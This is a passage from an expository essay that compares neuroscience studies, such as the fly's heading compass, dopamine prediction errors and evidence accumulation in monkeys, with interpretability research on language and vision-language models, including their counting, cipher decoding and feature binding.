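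Seelig and Jayaraman tested whether the bump was simply a response to the single stripe on the screen. They showed the fly a scene with many features, which should produce a wider and more complicated pattern if the cells map what the fly sees. The scene still produced one bump, about 85° wide compared with 82° for the stripe. Two identical stripes on opposite sides also produced one bump. In darkness the bump followed the fly's turns, with errors that built up over time, and when the fly stood still it sometimes held its position for more than 30 seconds.

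All of this could be true even if another circuit calculated the heading and these "compass cells" merely copied it. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by using light to activate compass cells at a chosen place. As an artificial bump formed there, the natural bump faded away. When they switched off the light, the artificial bump settled at a natural strength and either stayed put for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the cells were only copying, the natural bump should have returned.

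The experiment also distinguished the ring attractor from a simpler winner-take-all circuit, in which every position suppresses every other. That circuit would also allow only one bump, but the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. In darkness, the observed bump drifted gradually around the ring, as expected if neighbouring cells support each other. When Kim and colleagues lit two places at once, they could always extinguish one bump by making the light at the other place bright enough, so the positions do compete.

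Researchers also found the rotation cells. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, studied cells that appear to receive the heading signal in one structure and send it back to the ellipsoid body shifted slightly, clockwise from one side of the brain and anticlockwise from the other. The cells respond to both heading and turning, as the model requires. During fast turns, their bump ran up to about 20° ahead of the compass bump in the ellipsoid body. In the structure where they receive the signal, however, it lagged by as much as 45°, which the simple version of the model had not predicted.

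*A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that the fly needs these cells to track its heading in the dark, and that stimulating them shifts the heading signal predictably. The fly also acts on the shifted signal. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, researchers made the signal jump while a fly was walking steadily in one direction. The fly typically turned to compensate, and in 40% of trials the turn returned the signal to its original position.

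### How does such a small compass work?

*The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* mapped the connections in the fly's compass and found the core components of the theory, as well as some features nobody had predicted. The main puzzle now is the small number of cells. A ring of very many cells can hold any heading equally well, but a ring of only a few should hold some headings better than others, so the bump should slide towards the nearest of these whenever the fly stops.

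Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, found no sign of this in flies walking in the dark. They proved that even a tiny network can hold a continuous range of headings if its local excitation has exactly the right strength. In their units, a ring of six cells works at strengths of 12, 4 and 2.4, but at 6 or 3 the bump drifts to a fixed set of positions.

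Such precision is fragile. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks with the compass wiring of four flies to remember a heading. Most became nearly perfect ring attractors, with errors of around 1°, but changing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°. Small changes matter because their effects compound. If the difference between two stored headings shrinks by 1% at every step, 63% of it is gone after 100 steps. Synapses in a living fly presumably vary by more than 1%, so the real circuit must either correct itself or tolerate some drift, and it does drift gradually in darkness.

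Researchers also disagree about how much the exact wiring matters. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, compared models of fly circuits with real and scrambled wiring. Some apparent advantages of real wiring reversed once the models' settings had to agree with independent measurements, but in every comparison the compass needed its real layout to hold a bump. Yad and Nabila found that networks trained on thoroughly shuffled wiring could also hold a heading, though on a distorted loop instead of a round ring. Perhaps training can make up for poor wiring in ways that adjusting a few biological settings can't.

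The same algorithm may exist in vertebrates, but the evidence is thinner. Nobody has been able to measure the connections between head-direction cells in mammals. In zebrafish, researchers first found what looked like a single ring. This suggested that turning might move the bump by changing the strength of connections within the ring, without any rotation cells. A later study found that the ring was three intermingled rings, one that represents heading and two that shift it, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *Neuroscience*.

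### Learning to predict rewards

An animal that hears a tone before it gets juice should learn to expect juice when it hears the tone. Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that neuroscientists borrowed from machine learning, does this by comparing successive predictions, so it can learn before the final outcome is known. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives the error at each moment as:

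*δ*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γV*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

- *r*(*t*) is the reward received at time *t*.
- *V*(*t*) is the future reward predicted at time *t*, and *V*(*t* + 1) is the prediction one step later.
- *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes distant rewards count for less.

The algorithm then adds a fraction of the error to *V*(*t*). Suppose each trial consists of a tone, a wait, and juice worth 1. Let *γ* be 1 and the fraction be one half. All predictions start at 0, and the prediction before the tone stays at 0 because the tone comes at unpredictable times.

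| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the wait starts | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. The neurons fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the burst came after the signal and no longer after the juice. If the juice didn't come, the neurons' firing rate dropped below normal at the moment it was due.

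That dip is the most informative part of the match. Neurons that only signalled reward would still respond to expected juice, and neurons that signalled surprise should fire more, not less, when the juice didn't arrive.

Later experiments showed that dopamine also causes learning. If a rat already knows that a sound predicts sugar, and a light then comes on with the sound, the rat normally learns little about the light. Temporal-difference learning explains this, since the rat fully expects the sugar and has no error left to learn from. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated the rats' dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived, in effect adding an error, and the rats learned more about the light.

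### Looking forwards or backwards?

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a different algorithm in 2022. In their account, an animal that receives a reward looks back for what preceded the reward. Dopamine signals a causal link between the two, and this signal only sometimes resembles a prediction error. They called the model ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

Suppose a tone sounds ten times, a drop of juice follows five of the tones, and no other juice is given. Looking forwards, juice follows half of the tones, and looking backwards, a tone precedes every drop. If the experimenter now gives five more drops without a tone, juice still follows half of the tones, but a tone precedes only half of the drops.

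Qian and colleagues used extra rewards of this kind to test the two accounts against each other. In one condition the extra rewards came without warning, and in the other a different cue announced them. The original cue precedes the same share of rewards in both conditions, so a simple backward-looking account predicts that its link with reward should weaken equally. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning. Temporal-difference learning can explain this, because unannounced rewards make the animal expect some reward all the time, so the cue adds less to that expectation.

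*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, defends the backward-looking account by proposing that animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as alike. If every reward follows one cue or the other, the shared association survives and protects the original one. This is possible, but it is an extra assumption. It would be more convincing if a separate test showed that the animals did confuse the cues, and that those that confused them most lost the least of the original association.

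A stronger result supports the backward-looking account. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, from February 2026, found that how much mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If one mouse gets a reward every minute for an hour and another gets one every ten minutes, the second has a tenth as many experiences but learns about ten times as much from each, so both learn about the same amount in the hour. Dopamine responses changed at the same rates as behaviour.

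Standard temporal-difference models predict that more pairings in an hour will produce more learning. But the formula for *δ* doesn't specify what fraction of the error to learn from, so a modeller could make that fraction grow with the time between rewards. The result counts against the usual versions more than against the error signal itself. Still, anyone who makes this change should explain why the brain would work this way.

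In a third proposal, *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue that learning depends on how much a cue reveals about when the reward will come. A tone that comes ten seconds before juice is very informative if juice usually comes every ten minutes, but much less so if juice comes every twenty seconds. They report that dopamine release also follows how informative the cue is. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, had already reviewed evidence that dopamine's role in learning goes well beyond attaching values to cues.

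Steinberg's experiment is good evidence that dopamine is a cause of learning, but it can't settle the argument over which algorithm the brain uses, because dopamine also helps drive learning in Jeong's account.

### Adding up noisy evidence

In a common test of decision-making, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks left or right to report their overall direction. Most of the dots move at random. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* describes a version in which the share of dots moving together varies from 0% to about 51%, and the monkey answers whenever it is ready.

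In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to psychology, the decider adds up evidence as it arrives and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower bound. Suppose the dots are moving right, and each glimpse of them adds 1 to the total if it favours right and subtracts 1 if it favours left. The decider answers "right" at the upper bound and "left" at the lower one.

| Chance that a glimpse favours right | Bound | Correct answers | Average number of glimpses |
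|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 60% | ±5 | 88% | 19.2 |
| 80% | ±3 | 98% | 4.8 |

Clearer evidence makes decisions faster and more accurate, while a higher bound makes them slower and more accurate. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* explains that one mechanism thus accounts for both choices and response times. If the decider knows how reliable each glimpse is, this mechanism is also optimal, in that no other rule reaches the same accuracy with fewer glimpses on average.

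The lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, is a region of the monkey's parietal cortex with cells that fire when the animal plans to look at a particular place. While a monkey watches the dots, the average activity of cells for the chosen side rises, and it rises faster when the motion is stronger. This rise looks very much like the running total.

However, an average across trials can ramp even if no single trial does. Suppose a cell jumps from 20 to 60 spikes per second at a random moment in the first 400 milliseconds. After 200 milliseconds it has jumped on half of the trials, so its average rate is 40, though it never fires at that rate. In 2015, Kenneth Latimer, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues reported that a sudden jump described the activity of most LIP cells they analysed better than a gradual climb did.

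One cell fires too few spikes to show clearly what happens on a single trial. Researchers need to record simultaneously from many cells that represent the same place, and *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that such cells are scattered through LIP with little order. New probes with very many recording sites made these recordings possible. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded many LIP cells with these probes and combined their activity into one signal for each decision. The signal wandered up and down as it climbed, as a noisy running total should, and it was related to the choice and response time on that trial. Several ways of weighting the cells gave the same overall result.

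This is strong evidence against a single jump shared by all the cells. It is weaker evidence against jumps in individual cells, because cells that jump at different moments could produce a gradual climb when researchers add their activity together. That would still be accumulation, but the running total would be in the population's combined activity and not in any one cell.

### Does LIP make the decision?

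A year after Latimer's paper, Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced LIP, and the monkeys judged the motion about as well as before. Silencing MT, an earlier area that responds to motion, badly impaired their judgments. Silencing LIP can still affect other choices, however. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites experiments in which monkeys with LIP silenced were less likely to look towards the affected side when free to choose either.

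LIP may receive a copy of a total that the brain calculates elsewhere, or it may normally contribute to the calculation, with other areas taking over when it fails. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* supports the second interpretation. Silencing parietal cortex did impair the decisions of monkeys judging motion or the order of two flashes, but the animals compensated on two different time scales. Averaging over whole sessions could therefore easily hide the impairment.

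The bound may be applied in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when researchers silenced part of this structure, activity in LIP built up for longer and reached a higher level before the monkey answered, 26.4 spikes per second instead of 20.6. We would expect this if the superior colliculus detects when the total is high enough, and silencing it raises the bound. The result also suggests that LIP's activity is part of the process that leads to an answer, though it may not be the only running total.

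### What made the compass easier to test?

The ring attractor model made the unusual prediction that some cells respond only to a combination of heading and turning, with outputs displaced in the direction of the turn. Few other algorithms would predict such cells. The dip in dopamine firing was similarly distinctive, at least until someone proposed another algorithm that could produce it. A ramp in LIP firing is much less distinctive, because jumps, accumulation and a growing urge to answer could all produce one.

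Researchers were also lucky in the fly's anatomy. A microscope can view all the compass cells at once, laid out in order of heading, so the bump is visible on every trial without averaging. If those cells had been scattered like the ones in LIP, the same algorithm would have been far harder to find, and the zebrafish's hidden rings suggest that researchers could easily have mistaken it for a different one.

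The most important difference is the kind of intervention. Silencing an area tests whether an animal can manage without it, but the result is ambiguous if other areas can compensate. Kim and colleagues instead replaced one heading with another and observed what the circuit did next, much as researchers do with activation patching in a trained network. The rival accounts predicted that the old bump would return, that the new one would jump, or that the new one would stay and drift. The equivalent for LIP would be to set the running total to a chosen value halfway through a decision and see whether the monkey adds later evidence to it. Timothy Hanks, Jochen Ditterich and Michael Shadlen came closest in 2006, when they stimulated LIP electrically while monkeys watched the dots. The stimulation changed both choices and response times, but only slightly.

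## What changes when the system is a trained network?

In a trained network, the kind of intervention still missing for LIP takes a few lines of code. Researchers can read every weight and activation, change any part and restore it, retrain the network, and look up its training objective. Each of these abilities removes a problem that has hindered research on brains.

### Which problems go away?

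Brain researchers often work with sparse or indirect signals, such as a few spikes from an LIP cell or the calcium level in a T5 cell. With a trained network, they can record the exact value of every activation for a single input.

When researchers silence part of a brain, the animal may learn to compensate. A network's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can't relearn a lost function, though it can still have a backup if training gave it two routes to the same result. Researchers can also undo a change to the network exactly and try another on the same input. Access to the network's internal steps weakens Anderson's argument that a rival theory can always match behaviour, since the rival now has to match those steps too.

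Evolution happened once, but engineers can train a network many times from different starting weights. Comparing the results shows which features of a solution the task requires and which are accidents. For example, T4 cells preferred opposite directions in different copies of the fly network, yet the 50 copies performed almost equally well. Very few people could afford to repeat a training run for the largest language models.

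The last advantage is at the computational level. Engineers write a network's training objective into a program, whereas psychologists doing a rational analysis have to infer people's goals. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with the objective because it is one of the few things researchers understand well about a large language model (LLM), a network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They also point out that companies keep the weights and training data of many leading models private. Outsiders can then study only the models' behaviour, much like psychologists before modern brain recording.

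Keller and Eisenmann (2026) observe in *Understanding Large Language Models* that we understand the hardware, the program and the objective, but still fail to predict many of the abilities that emerge. In one of their examples, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate, but it could give the same answer when the bag was transparent. Models avoided many such mistakes when the story spelled out that people can see through a transparent bag, so the errors may reflect gaps in what the models had learned about bags more than an inability to track beliefs.

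### What follows from next-word prediction?

We can still predict some surprising failures from the training objective. People use LLMs to count, decode messages and write programs, but most of an LLM's training is predicting the next word of internet text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares this mismatch to the human spine, which evolved in animals that walked on four legs and gives many people back pain now that we walk on two.

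Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output, given an input, is proportional to:

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The second factor is how common the output is in general. It shouldn't matter when a task has only one right answer, because the first factor is then zero for every other answer. But networks rarely produce probabilities of exactly zero, so some wrong answers remain possible, and the common ones have an advantage.

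Suppose an LLM has to count the letters in a list of 29. Its estimate of the first factor is 0.6 for "29" and 0.3 for "30", and "30" is four times as common in text. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "29" and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for "30", so the model gives the wrong answer. If the list has 30 letters and the two estimates are swapped, the products are 0.3 for "29" and 2.4 for "30", so the model answers correctly. The estimates are equally uncertain in both cases, but the model gets only one list right. An ideal observer in the bar task also favours the more common answer. This helps in the bar task because most of the bars are A bars, but in a counting experiment a list of 30 is no more likely than a list of 29.

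McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, with 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in 97% of lists of 30 and 17% of lists of 29, which works out to 29 and 5 correct answers.

Large numbers also tend to be rare in text, so the researchers had to check that GPT-4 wasn't simply worse at long lists. Its accuracy at counting letters correlated at 0.88 with how common the number is and at 0.76 with the number's size. They also compared numbers at least twice as common as each of their four nearest neighbours with those neighbours. The neighbours are the same size on average, but the models did much better on the common numbers.

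Ciphers gave more direct evidence about the algorithm. Moving every letter back *n* places in the alphabet decodes a message that was encoded by moving every letter forward *n* places, whatever *n* is. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common ones online, but fewer than 3% for any other shift, so it can't have been reliably following the general procedure. For one message about a doctor of humanities, with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This makes sense if the model could get almost nothing from the input and fell back on what is common in text. Anthropic's Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts too, so it may have had a more general method.

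McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for LLMs, not that any are impossible. They also accept that any system that models text would probably favour common outputs, and that any statistical learner would do better on common tasks. The results are therefore consistent with an explanation based on next-word prediction, but they don't show that it is the cause. Ball (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, warns against generalising from particular scores, because GPT-4's success at counting an item changed with details such as whether the item made up 50% or 70% of the list.

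### How do newer models do?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a newer model than GPT-4 that it had trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did far better than earlier models on rare tasks, but that the probability of the answer still affected its accuracy. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

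Some tasks had become too easy for accuracy to be informative. o1 was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words, and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, a much rarer task. But it produced far more text before answering in the rarer version. The length of its reasoning served the same purpose as response times in Sternberg's experiments, where the students also made very few mistakes.

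Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models on counting identical items in a list without tools. The median model could count up to 50 items and the best up to 627, so most models can now count a list of 29. Accuracy stays close to perfect up to a model's limit, then collapses within a narrow range. The limit also depends on the format. One leading model could count to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did.

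Some errors beyond the limit fit the older explanation, because many of the wrong answers are round numbers, but others don't. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors past its limit, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. 217 is not obviously more common in text than 317. The model seems instead to lose a hundred and keep the rest of the count. This is a hypothesis about the algorithm, like the bugs used to explain children's subtraction errors.

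Dai and Fan also compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. In the median pair, the model wrote 224 times as much text with reasoning on, but the median change in the counting limit was zero. When models had to track objects as they swapped places, reasoning raised the limit in 12 of 13 cases, typically more than fourfold. Dai and Fan suggest that a written note helps only if the model can tie it to a place in the input. "The key is now in box 2" belongs to a particular swap, whereas "40 so far" could belong anywhere in a row of identical letters. This explanation is plausible, and no one would have guessed it from the training objective.

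### Is full access enough?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on a chip that people already understood completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers. The simulation they used included every wire and all 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Then they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

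| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |

No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, though some were necessary for only one game and could easily be mistaken for specialised ones. Transistors carry out small operations such as adding binary digits, and different games happen to depend on different transistors.

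Recordings were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one. A statistical method for finding causes detected that the chip's registers, which hold numbers, influence its accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

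The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Unlike the chip, brains vary from moment to moment and contain a lot of redundancy. This is a reasonable defence of brain research, but it helps people who study trained networks less, because those networks normally produce the same activations for the same input.

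Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive and suggest a better experiment. They say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as the same sum. They also say that testing the right structure would be fairly easy once someone had proposed it. For example, someone who suspected that part of the chip adds binary digits could set both of its inputs to 1 and check for a 0 on the output wire and a 1 on the carry wire. The study is therefore a good argument for having a candidate algorithm before collecting the data.

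Activations in a language model can be misleading in the same way as the transistors. Dai and Fan looked for the number of items being counted inside six models with public weights. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, they could read the count from a weighted sum of the activations, but changing that sum almost never changed the answer. In three of the models, the answer did change when they shifted the count at the positions of all the items, halfway through the layers.

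They also transferred the internal activity for the last 8 to 12 items of one list into another. In one model, this made the count continue from the first list's total in 10 of 13 cases, but it worked less than half the time in two other models. Researchers can therefore make the same mistake with a network as with the chip, but they can check for it within the same study.

### Can several explanations pass the same test?

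Researchers who try to explain a network often look for a circuit, a subset of its units and connections that reproduces some behaviour by itself. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether this search leads to a unique explanation. They trained networks on logic functions, such as answering "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough that they could check every candidate explanation.

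They found no unique explanation at any stage. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms and tested each with interventions, more than one passed, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

A two-unit network can illustrate the result about algorithms. It answers "yes" if the first unit's value minus twice the second's is above ½.

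| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | First − 2 × second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

One algorithm uses the first unit to check whether at least one input is on and the second unit to check whether both are. It answers "yes" if only the first check succeeds. Another algorithm counts the inputs that are on, stores the count in the two units together, and answers "yes" if the count is one. Both algorithms pass every swap. If the network runs on 0 and 0 but the first unit gets its activation from 1 and 1, the result is 2 and the answer becomes "yes". The first algorithm predicts this, because "at least one" is now true and "both" is still false. The second algorithm makes no prediction about changing one unit alone, but it correctly predicts what happens when both change.

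These two algorithms are compatible, so it may not matter which one a researcher reports. Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose a network has two halves that each solve the task by different steps, and it answers "yes" if either half does. Each half gets every answer right with the other switched off, so a researcher could find one and miss the other. Swapping activations would reveal the mistake, because the answer to a "yes" input would stay "yes" even if one half's activations were replaced with those from a "no" input.

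Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict and control a network. That seems right as long as the competing explanations give the same predictions in the cases that matter. A researcher can check all four cases for a network with two binary inputs. But an LLM can receive more texts than anyone could test, so two explanations that give the same predictions for every tested input could give different predictions for the next one.

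Finding a circuit can also take too long. A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ possible subsets of units. At a billion subsets a second, checking them all takes about a second for 30 units and about 40 trillion years for 100. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Federico Adolfi and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, many versions of the problem have no efficient method that works in every case. In many versions, even an approximate answer is hard to find. Efficient methods do exist for some more modest questions about circuits.

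These results cover the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. But researchers would then have to say what makes them easier, as van Rooij and Kwisthout asked psychologists to do. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a quick search has found the best circuit or just the first one that worked.

### Where do Marr's levels fit?

Ku and colleagues use Marr's levels to sort methods for studying LLMs. At the computational level, they place methods that predict a model's behaviour from its training objective or compare its behaviour with an ideal. For example, for any two events, the probabilities of A and of B should add up to the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". If a model answers 50%, 40%, 30% and 70% for these, the first two add up to 90% and the last two to 100%, so its judgements are incoherent. GPT-4 made systematic errors that resembled people's. Marr's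 rules for the cash register were the same kind of requirement as this probability rule.

At the algorithmic level, researchers use patterns of errors as evidence. A system that processes several objects at once should confuse them more often when they share features. Models that take both images and text do make such errors, such as reporting a red circle when the picture contains a red square and a blue circle. This suggests parallel processing, although Townsend's work gives reason for caution about inferring that from behaviour alone. Activation patching and other work on units and weights belongs to the implementation level.

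Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, considers Marr's levels useful but calls them a "leaky abstraction", because researchers have to justify where they draw the line between levels. Researchers draw it in different places. Ku and colleagues treat weights and units as the implementation, but concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Keller and Eisenmann treat the computer's logic gates as the physical substrate, and the series of matrix multiplications that turns input text into output as the well-defined algorithm.

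When people ask how a model counts, the algorithm they want to know about can't be the matrix multiplications, because those are already known and are the same whether the model is counting letters or decoding a cipher. McClamrock suggests treating the levels as questions one can ask about any layer of a system. That works well here, because the multiplications implement the counting procedure and the chips implement the multiplications.

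A network's training objective doesn't fully settle the computational level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses deception as its main example. Researchers can ask which units represent the truth and which represent the intention to deceive at the implementation level, and how the model combines the two to produce an answer at the algorithmic level. At the computational level, they can ask what purpose deception serves in the model's behaviour and what would count as lying for a system of this kind. According to the paper, most research has focused on the implementation level, while the computational level remains relatively unexplored. Next-word prediction doesn't define a lie, so researchers have to define one before they can look for the algorithm.

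## How have hypotheses from cognitive science fared in trained networks?

Researchers can sometimes borrow a task definition from psychologists who have already analysed the task in people. One such task is tracking which features belong to which object.

### Binding features to objects

A system that only detects red, blue, a square and a circle can't tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Psychologists call this the binding problem. In 1980, Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed that people register simple features everywhere at once but have to attend to objects one at a time to combine their features correctly. This explains why people find a red letter among black ones equally fast however many black ones there are, but slow down with every extra item when they need both colour and shape to recognise the target.

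The problem arises with a compositional code, which uses the same representation of "red" for every red object. With six colours and six shapes, such a code needs 12 representations, and what a system learns about red squares carries over to red circles. A conjunctive code has a separate representation for each of the 36 combinations, so features can't get mixed up, but much less carries over. Binding errors therefore suggest a compositional code and a system that processes several objects at once.

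Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for such errors in four vision-language models, which take images as well as text: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four found a green circle among up to 50 red ones without error. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more.

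A simple limit on the number of objects could also explain this decline, so the researchers varied how easily features could get mixed up. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might lead a model to report a yellow X. Models made more errors when describing scenes with more sets like this. They also counted objects better when the objects all had different colours and shapes, which a simple limit on number wouldn't predict.

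These results are behavioural, and the models are now old. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave newer models a similar search, for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 items, accuracy was:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% (chance) |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 98% |

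*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes artificial vision models as much worse at binding than the brain, but the studies it cites for this are from 2023 to 2025, and the best models have largely stopped making the errors those studies report.

With accuracy near its ceiling, Wick counted the words or parts of words (tokens) that a model wrote before answering, as a substitute for response time. Models wrote no more for larger displays when colour alone identified the target. When they needed both colour and shape, GPT-5.5 wrote more for each extra item, as people take longer:

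| Extra effort per item | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, colour and shape | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
| GPT-5.5, colour and shape | 5.0 tokens | 2.9 tokens |
| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

A one-by-one search that stops at the target should take more effort per item when the target is absent. The second row has the opposite order, and Wick concludes that the models aren't checking item by item when they answer "no". But the third row has the human order, so the reversal may depend more on the task than on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote only three or four tokens in the black-letter task, whatever the number of items, and always answered correctly. As Townsend warned about response times, a rising line mainly shows that capacity is limited, so researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it searches.

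### Position as a label

Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that people track objects with visual indices, which pick out an object without describing it, as a pointing finger does. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found something similar in the open-weight model Qwen2-VL-7B. To describe an object, the model first computes the object's position, in roughly layers 18 to 21, and then uses that position to retrieve its colour and shape.

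To test this, they asked for the colour of one of four objects and swapped its position information with another object's. The model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair. They also traced binding errors to this mechanism. With nine objects, the model described the missing one correctly in 99% of trials when every object had its own colour and shape, but in 89% when the objects shared three colours and three shapes. Replacing the position signal in the harder trials with an average from the easier ones raised accuracy to 94%. With 16 objects, the same replacement raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% in the easier trials. Poor position signals therefore seem to cause about half of the drop in accuracy, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

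Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, designed a test in which each hypothesis predicts a different colour. Suppose two images each show three squares in a row, and the model is asked for the colour of one square in each. The right answer for the first image is red, the colour of its first square, and the right answer for the second is black, the colour of its third square. The third square in the first image is blue. The researchers ran the model on the first image but replaced its activity at the last text position with the activity from the second, one layer at a time. The answer should become blue if that activity carries "the third object", and black if it already carries the colour.

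In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer stayed red for layers 0 to 19, then became blue for layers 20 to 22 and black from layer 23 on. The model therefore looks up the colour only after it has chosen a position. Cui and colleagues found consistent results in all five models they tested, which came from three families.

They also found that most of the position information comes from the part of the network that first processes the image, rather than from the language model that receives its output. The information is spread over the background as well as the objects, so it resembles a grid behind the whole scene more than a set of pointers to individual objects. Amplifying this information corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers about everyday photographs.

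A model could also use an item's content as a label, instead of its position. If a text says which item is in which box, a model could find the jam's box by remembering that the jam came second, or by matching the word "jam". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes earlier evidence that language models use both methods. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) tested which one models rely on, using pairs of texts for which the two methods give different answers. Models trained only on text relied on position, while versions also trained on images matched the content. The same task therefore led to different algorithms, depending on the training data.

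### Does attending to one object at a time help?

If interference causes binding errors, processing objects one at a time should prevent them. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) first checked that Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a compositional code, the kind that would cause interference. The similarities between its representations of coloured shapes correlated at 0.93 with those expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with those expected from a conjunctive one.

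The researchers then studied Molmo-7B, which its developers had trained to write down each object's coordinates before giving a total. The model's internal attention moved from object to object along with the coordinates, though it hadn't been trained to do this. When the researchers replaced its attention to one object with its attention to a later one, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they made it return to an earlier object, it went on to the next uncounted object instead of recounting from the earlier one, so it also keeps a record of which objects it has counted.

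Finally, they trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count up to ten objects. One answered directly, and the other listed coordinates first. Both learned the task, but on images with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% while the other still did well. Treisman and Gelade's theory would predict this. The result shows that a one-at-a-time procedure is enough to avoid these errors, but not that GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 uses one.

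### Does a network that predicts hold a Bayesian belief?

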